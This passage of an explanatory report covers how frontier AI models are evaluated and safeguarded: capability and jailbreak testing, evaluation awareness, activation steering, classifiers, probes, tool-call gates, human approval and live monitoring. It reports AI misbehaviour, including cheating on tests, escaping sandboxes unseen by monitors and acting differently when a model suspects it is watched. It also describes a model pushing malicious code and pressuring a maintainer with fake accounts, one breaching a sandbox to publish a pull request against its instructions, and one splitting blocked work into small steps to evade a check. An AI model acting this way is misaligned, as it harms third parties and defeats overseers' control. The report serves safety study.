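Anthropic runs the models itself, so it could adjust these conditions from one version to the next. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the decision right before publishing the weights.

### Which test informs which decision?

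Capability tests mainly help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and what access to allow. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

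Test scores are hard to turn into such a judgement. When teams used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious problem because, unless someone sets that number beforehand, no single increase in a series of small ones may seem large enough to act on.

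A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic.

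Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating sometimes attempted it in hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

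Adversarial testing helps developers decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for the planned release. Testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it still kept a wider safety margin, blocking some harmless requests, because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks is much less conclusive than a successful one, because other people may have more time or better ideas.

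Behavioural audits measure what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked it to misbehave. They inform the developer's overall assessment of the model's alignment, and so how much freedom it can safely have. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but cautioned that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

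UK AISI also ran a sandbox test on Mythos 5.2, but measured ability instead of tendency. It had models try to escape while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The test is part of the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures here come from a Chinese news article about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of the model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for previously tested models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test episodes.

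The two results are compatible, because a model that rarely leaves its sandbox can still be good at leaving it unnoticed. UK AISI's result is a reason not to depend on a monitor that reads only actions, though a company that saw only Anthropic's result might think a simple monitor was enough.

### From the test to real use

All these decisions assume that the model will behave in use roughly as it did in the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, describes several reasons why this assumption often fails for agents.

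One limit of evaluation is that tests can only imitate the outside services, changing data and people's responses that an agent's behaviour depends on. A report-writing agent might pass every test on invented customer records, then open a real table of financial data because the table has a misleading name.

Real work can also last longer than a test. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a 50-step test has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one, while a 5,000-step run has about a 39% chance. This assumes that the chance per step stays constant, but Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory and the surrounding workflow change. Only 14 of the papers they surveyed dealt mainly with whether results hold over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. In practice, OpenAI's tests missed failures that appeared in a long-running model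 in 2026.

Even with identical tasks of identical length, an agent may take a different path each time, so a clean test may be partly luck. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

After 300 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures if a company then carried out 100,000 similar runs. More test runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test.

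### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. 凤凰网 reports that in UK AISI's testing, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain-of-thought.

In its own audits, Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, beyond merely considering it. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts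 reached this score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of in which direction, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A simple calculation shows why that matters:

**measured rate of misbehaviour = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₂**

Here r is the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is in a test, b₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and b₂ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose that r is 96%, b₁ is 1% and b₂ is 40%. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then about 2.6%, although the model misbehaves 40% of the time when it doesn't think it is in a test. A model that misbehaves 2.6% of the time in both kinds of run would get the same result. A low rate of misbehaviour and a high rate of awareness are therefore consistent with very different models. These rates are illustrative, and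 the 96% from UK AISI's test is not an estimate of r, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't.

There is some evidence that b₁ and b₂ now differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other tempting environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw. peralice chose the added line because it had been the most telling in earlier experiments, and calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

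Earlier studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between contexts, and another in which awareness that models stated had limited effect on their behaviour. Those results are reassuring about the models studied, but it seems unwise to assume they hold for a new model, because Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted so differently to the same line.

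This awareness is also hard to measure. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. A simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. A reviewer who only reads transcripts could therefore miss the awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to tell tests from real use. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another near chance, so a low score may reflect the question more than the model's ability to recognize tests.

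Sometimes a model's awareness that it is being tested keeps evaluators from drawing any conclusion. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Such a result isn't evidence of a problem, but the developer shouldn't treat it as a pass.

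### Making a model act as if it were in use

Evaluators can try to hide the signs of a test. They can also alter the model's internal state during the test so that it behaves as if it were in use, an approach Hua and colleagues developed in 2025. Altering the state this way only makes sense in evaluation, because in operation the model is already in use.

The method is called activation steering. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the text so far. To find out how these numbers differ between tests and real use, Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gives a direction:

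**v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")**

During the test, software adds a multiple of this direction to the activations:

**new activations = old activations + α × c**

Here c is v rescaled to the typical size of the model's activations, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "real user" and a negative one towards "AI evaluator". If conversations typically score +2 along this direction and tests score −1, adding 3 to a test's score makes it look like a conversation in this one respect. The weights don't change, so the effect disappears when the software stops adding the numbers.

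Heidari and colleagues found that steering models towards "AI evaluator" made them say more about being in a test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, so the direction influences something related to awareness. But an evaluator needs to steer the opposite way, and that did not consistently reduce such remarks, mainly because the models rarely made them without steering. Strong steering also damaged the output, and one model sometimes returned nothing. The experiments measured what models said about tests, so they don't establish that a steered model behaves as it would in use.

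Evaluators have already used steering in the alignment evaluation of a leading model, Mythos Preview, according to Apollo Research (2026), which argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do such work. Someone who can only send prompts and read answers cannot steer a model in this way. Evaluators also have to recalculate the steering direction for each model. *AuditBench* (2026), which uses steering to get models to admit to hidden behaviours, reports that the same prompts produce different directions in models with different weights.

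If a steered model misbehaves more, the developer has good reason to investigate, though the steering may have disrupted the model in some other way. If its behaviour stays the same, either the model acts consistently or the steering failed to remove its awareness of being tested. An independent comparison would help to separate these possibilities. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) makes such a comparison for gender bias, between steering models along a gender direction and changing the names in the text. With the most strongly masculine and feminine names, changing the names gave results close to those from steering. For evaluation awareness, the equivalent would be to compare steered tests with records of real use. Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine a model's internals promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for the weakening of other kinds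 of oversight.

### When the test itself does harm

A model can also be wrong about what is part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI found that agents had acted against real people during its hacking tests. The agents had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, and UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

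Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test.

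In another hacking test, a configuration error by UK AISI made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The model's score would have shown only that it hadn't solved the task. UK AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

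Evaluators routinely switch off a product's usual safeguards to measure what the model can do, so protection against such incidents has to come from the environment and from live monitors around it. Retrospective searches of transcripts help establish how common the problem is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts, made after the company's own four incidents, found no others as severe.

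UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. By the start of October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations in real time and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls may make the tests less realistic. UK AISI originally provided internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. A heavily restricted environment may also be easier to recognise as a test. One compromise is to allow the connections the task needs and hold any others at a gate until someone has checked them.

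## Which safeguards belong in operation, and what do they cost?

During training and evaluation, a developer can't know who will use a model, what they will ask it to do or what data they will give it. Safeguards that depend on these facts belong in operation. One example is a check on whether the report-writing agent has opened the financial data.

Sometimes acceptable use differs from harmful use only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic's explanation of the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5 mentions penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A criminal may take the same steps, and no training run can supply the information that distinguishes the two.

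The main safeguards in operation differ in what they read and what they can do:

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Who is acting and what type of action it is | Allow or refuse, by a rule set beforehand |
| Classifier on inputs and outputs | The request and the answer so far | Block the request or cut off the answer |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Raise an alarm or start a slower check |
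| Gate on tool calls | The proposed action and, in some designs, earlier steps | Allow, refuse or hold the action |
| Human approval | Whatever the software shows the person | Allow or refuse the action |
| Routing | A classifier's verdict | Have a weaker model answer |
| Shutting off access | Any evidence, including reports from outside | Stop one customer's use, or everyone's |

Permissions take the fewest resources to run. They can't separate harmless from harmful uses, but they are a good way to decide which actions need a closer check. The coding agent Claude Code uses them this way in auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the current project because the user can review those edits through version control.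 Most other actions, such as shell commands (instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier first.

Users often make permissions too broad for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed almost any command. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

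### Classifiers and probes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. It missed some harmful exchanges in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Human testers trying to break the safeguards found about 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from about 0.019, but the safeguards cost 50% more to run.

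Probes brought the cost down. A text classifier has to process the whole exchange again, whereas a probe uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. For each token, a simple probe calculates

**score = σ(w · a + b)**

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For example, with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the calculation takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

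In Anthropic's final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the system flagged at most about 1 in 2,000 harmless requests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

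The new system used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such a pair added about 23% to the computation. If that figure also applies to the pair in this comparison, the new system adds less than 1%.

Google DeepMind has studied probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The table shows the probe they selected for further experiments.

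| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful inputs missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually became harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
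| Requests that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did about as well overall as the language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The overall score reflects a value judgement by Kramár and colleagues, who counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the team almost never wanted to block ordinary users. Someone more worried about disguised attacks would prefer the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the probe's least certain 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. These rates come from test collections and may differ on live traffic, where Google now uses such probes.

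A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens.

A probe that monitors an agent must also locate the harm within a long run. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the alarm should stop, then start again if the model later begins to help. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to do this for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The researchers divided agents' trajectories into chunks, each containing a request, an action or an explanation, and had a language model label each chunk separately. The probe keeps a running memory, so each score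 reflects earlier messages.

With the alarm threshold set so that at most 5% of a collection of difficult but harmless trajectories triggered it, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, this estimate counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any time before the response ended, and by then a user reading along might already have what they wanted. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the system's output by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra graphics processor.

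### Gates on tool calls

Auto mode's classifier decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and prevents hostile instructions on a web page from reaching it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. It examines the same material again only if it flagged the action, and this time it reasons before deciding.

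| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. But there were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

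Anthropic has since improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a less favourable result, from a stress test with 128 scenarios. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of these never reached the classifier, but even among the types of action that do, the miss rate was about 70%. These figures should not be treated as rates for ordinary use, because the scenarios deliberately varied how much the agent's actions could affect. They do suggest that the gate's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

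A gate that relies on rules and simple pattern checks can be much faster. *Auditable Agents* reports measurements of Aegis, a gate that examines the content of each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

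Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if those attacks had been a random sample of the ones it would meet in use, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. The delay is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on how well the test attacks represent real ones.

The same gate also improves later audits. Suppose the report-writing agent tries to send an email, the gate blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a manager's approval. If the log contained only the final email, the run would look uneventful. Aegis records the blocked attempt, the approval and the final action as separate events, so an auditor can ask whether the rewrite fixed the problem or disguised it.

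Even a long log can be impossible to audit if it lacks a necessary field. If a company requires approval for external emails but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. A gate has to obtain this information to make its decision, so recording it takes little extra work. Aegis also links and signs its records cryptographically, so later tampering can be detected.

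### False alarms when harm is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a million actions:

- **true alarms:** 100 bad actions × 90% = 90
- **false alarms:** 999,900 good actions × 1% = 9,999

That is about 111 false alarms for each true one. If a person spent 5 minutes on every alarm, finding each bad action would take more than 9 hours of work.

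In general, with a share p of bad actions, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f:

**false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − p) / (c × p)**

The formula suggests two remedies. One is to reduce f with a second check. If the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, 81 true and 500 false alarms remain, or about 6 false alarms for each true one. With the second check, the monitor catches 81% of bad actions instead of 90%, the same kind of trade as in Claude Code. These figures assume that the second check doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

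The other remedy is to check only the kinds of action where p is higher. If 1 in 100 of the company's external emails breaks a policy, the original monitor raises only about 1.1 false alarms for each true one on those emails. This is a strong reason to let harmless kinds of action skip the monitor, as Claude Code does with file reads.

The effect of a false alarm on a run also matters. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If every alarm ended the run, false alarms would end more than half of such runs. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent with an explanation, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

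### Human approval and its limits

People can consider things that a classifier doesn't know, such as what a colleague said that morning. But they stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission, and Anthropic studied what this means for safety with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran.

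Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little, because they caught only 6 commands that it had allowed.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in users accepting auto mode. Data from real use provide some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

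The best response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often and about more important things. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting software approve low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. They warn that human review exists only in name if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

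The company could let the report-writing agent read and draft freely, and require a manager's approval only for emails to outsiders. The approval request should show that the agent has opened the financial data, because a manager who sees only a recipient and an "approve" button is unlikely to notice the problem. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

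### Routing to a weaker model

A refusal frustrates a user with a legitimate request. Routing reduces this frustration by sending the request to a model less capable of causing harm. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic used routing for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered these requests instead, and the software told the user about the switch.

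This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As with the flags in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that figure includes correct decisions as well as false alarms. Some false alarms were hard to justify from a user's point of view. Security specialist Matt Suiche said, according to SC Media, that even asking Fable to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic expected such complaints because it had set a wide safety margin. At first, the classifiers caught almost everything related to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August with more detailed rules about harmless uses reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but gives no miss rate. The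 improvement took about two months and required no change to Fable's weights, which is an advantage of safeguards in operation.

Routing requests to a weaker model is only safe if that model is weaker at the dangerous task. Anthropic reports that with routing switched on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, so users gained little offensive ability from the stronger model. As older models improve, a developer has to choose the substitute separately for each field. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, and its biology requests go to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access with fewer restrictions, and their applications give the developer some information about who is asking and why.

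### Shutting off access

The least selective safeguard is to suspend a model for everyone. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

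In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. By the time access to Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

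Shutting off access to a model stops misuse even when nobody yet knows how to recognise it. But it also stops every legitimate use, and it is impossible once the model's weights are public. It makes most sense as a temporary measure, when the possible harm is severe and no narrower safeguard is ready.

### Delay and privacy

Automatic checks can add little delay if most actions get only a fast one. A gate like Aegis, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, would add less than 2 seconds to a run with 200 tool calls. Slower checks are practical when a probe or a quick classifier selects the few cases that need them. Human decisions are slow, so they are best reserved for actions the company couldn't reverse.

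Privacy is harder to protect. A classifier can judge an exchange without storing it, but detecting an attack spread over many requests requires some record of the earlier ones. Anthropic therefore introduced a rule to keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. It also uses the records to find false alarms. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises limit the risk, but they don't help a business that isn't allowed to leave confidential data with a supplier.

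Anthropic is preparing a system for such customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that automatically monitors records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Customers can choose to hold the encryption keys themselves and to have no human reviewers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay for their own storage. This seems the best available compromise. Until it is ready, though, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any data retention, so Anthropic has no stored traffic from them to search for attacks that develop over several requests.

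### Gaps in coverage

No safeguard in operation covers everything. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, aren't meant to catch fraud. Sometimes a developer can close a gap by adding a check where information would otherwise get lost. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate work to another agent, which receives its instructions as if they came from the user. A dangerous task that the user never requested could therefore look authorised. To prevent this, auto mode checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still clear who chose it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back.

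One safeguard can also stop an attack that another misses. In an outside test, hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material succeeded in none of 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode and in 0.09% of attempts without it, so the models' own resistance accounted for most of the protection. If an attack did get past the model, the gate could still block the resulting action.

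Gradual changes are harder to detect. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system can look safe at every turn while risk builds up over a whole session, or across sessions if the agent saves misleading information in its memory. Google DeepMind's results fit this concern, since the selected probe missed about 9% of short harmful requests but 26% of conversations that became harmful gradually. A lower threshold would catch more of these conversations but also raise more false alarms. It is better to give the monitor the whole trajectory, as OpenAI did in 2026 for a model that worked on its own for long periods.

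## What happened when OpenAI paused a long-running model in 2026?

By March 2026, OpenAI already had software that read whole trajectories, but too late to change them. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed sessions in which OpenAI's staff used AI agents to write code. It read the conversation, the agent's chain-of-thought, its tool calls and their results. It then gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and alerted people to investigate. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unreviewed, mostly from unusual or local setups.

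The review began after a session ended and took place within 30 minutes, so it was a fast retrospective audit. OpenAI said shorter delays could eventually allow actions to be checked before the model takes them.

In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately, but this is a weak test because employees can only report what they notice. OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use.

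Reviewing a session only after it ends works less well as sessions get longer. If an agent does something harmful in the first hour of a three-day run, the review starts about 71 hours later. This may not have seemed urgent in March, when OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking could act independently for long enough to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. OpenAI based that assessment partly on monitoring a similar model in internal use, which had shown limited ability to stay coherent and keep to a goal.

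### A public pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access. The model then behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

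Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This model often kept trying, as it did in an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a track where the model and data are fixed and participants try to reach a target quality in as few training steps as possible.

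OpenAI's model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the public site GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a vulnerability and opened the pull request.

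OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already seen the method. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the pull request. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the AI company Prime Intellect was running on the contest. Prime Intellect had given its agents access to current pull requests, so one of them was able to build on work that OpenAI's model was never supposed to publish.

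Closing the pull request withdrew the submission, but people and agents who had read it still knew the method, so the upload could not be fully undone. The harm seems small, since the contest gained a useful technique.

The hour before the upload was the best chance to prevent it. A live monitor that detected the first attempts to get around the sandbox would have left plenty of time to stop the upload. Even a 30-minute review could have been fast enough if it had started early in that hour instead of after the session.

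### Why the existing checks were not enough

In another incident, a security check blocked the model, which then got around it in several steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The model stated its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read the trajectory could have seen it. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough for runs that last hours, days or weeks.

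OpenAI called these failures novel. The long-running model's persistence was new, but OpenAI's March monitor had already found a similar tactic. According to IT Brief UK, an agent that was denied access had split suspicious work into smaller steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. OpenAI then rewrote instructions that had encouraged this behaviour, which made similar incidents less common but didn't end them. The earlier finding would have been worth turning into a demanding test for the next model, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it tried this.

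OpenAI needed a check that read the whole sequence, as the March review did, but while the session was still running.

### Four changes across the three stages

OpenAI built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed. It argues that evaluations should resemble real use in the kind and length of work, and reports that improvements on the new ones led to safer behaviour in use. An advantage of basing evaluations on incidents is that the failures are known to occur in practice.

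OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as runs got longer, so OpenAI trained the model to retain them. After that, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. This training should help when a model loses track of a restriction, but it doesn't help when the model remembers the restriction and deliberately works around it. OpenAI doesn't say which of these explains the pull request.

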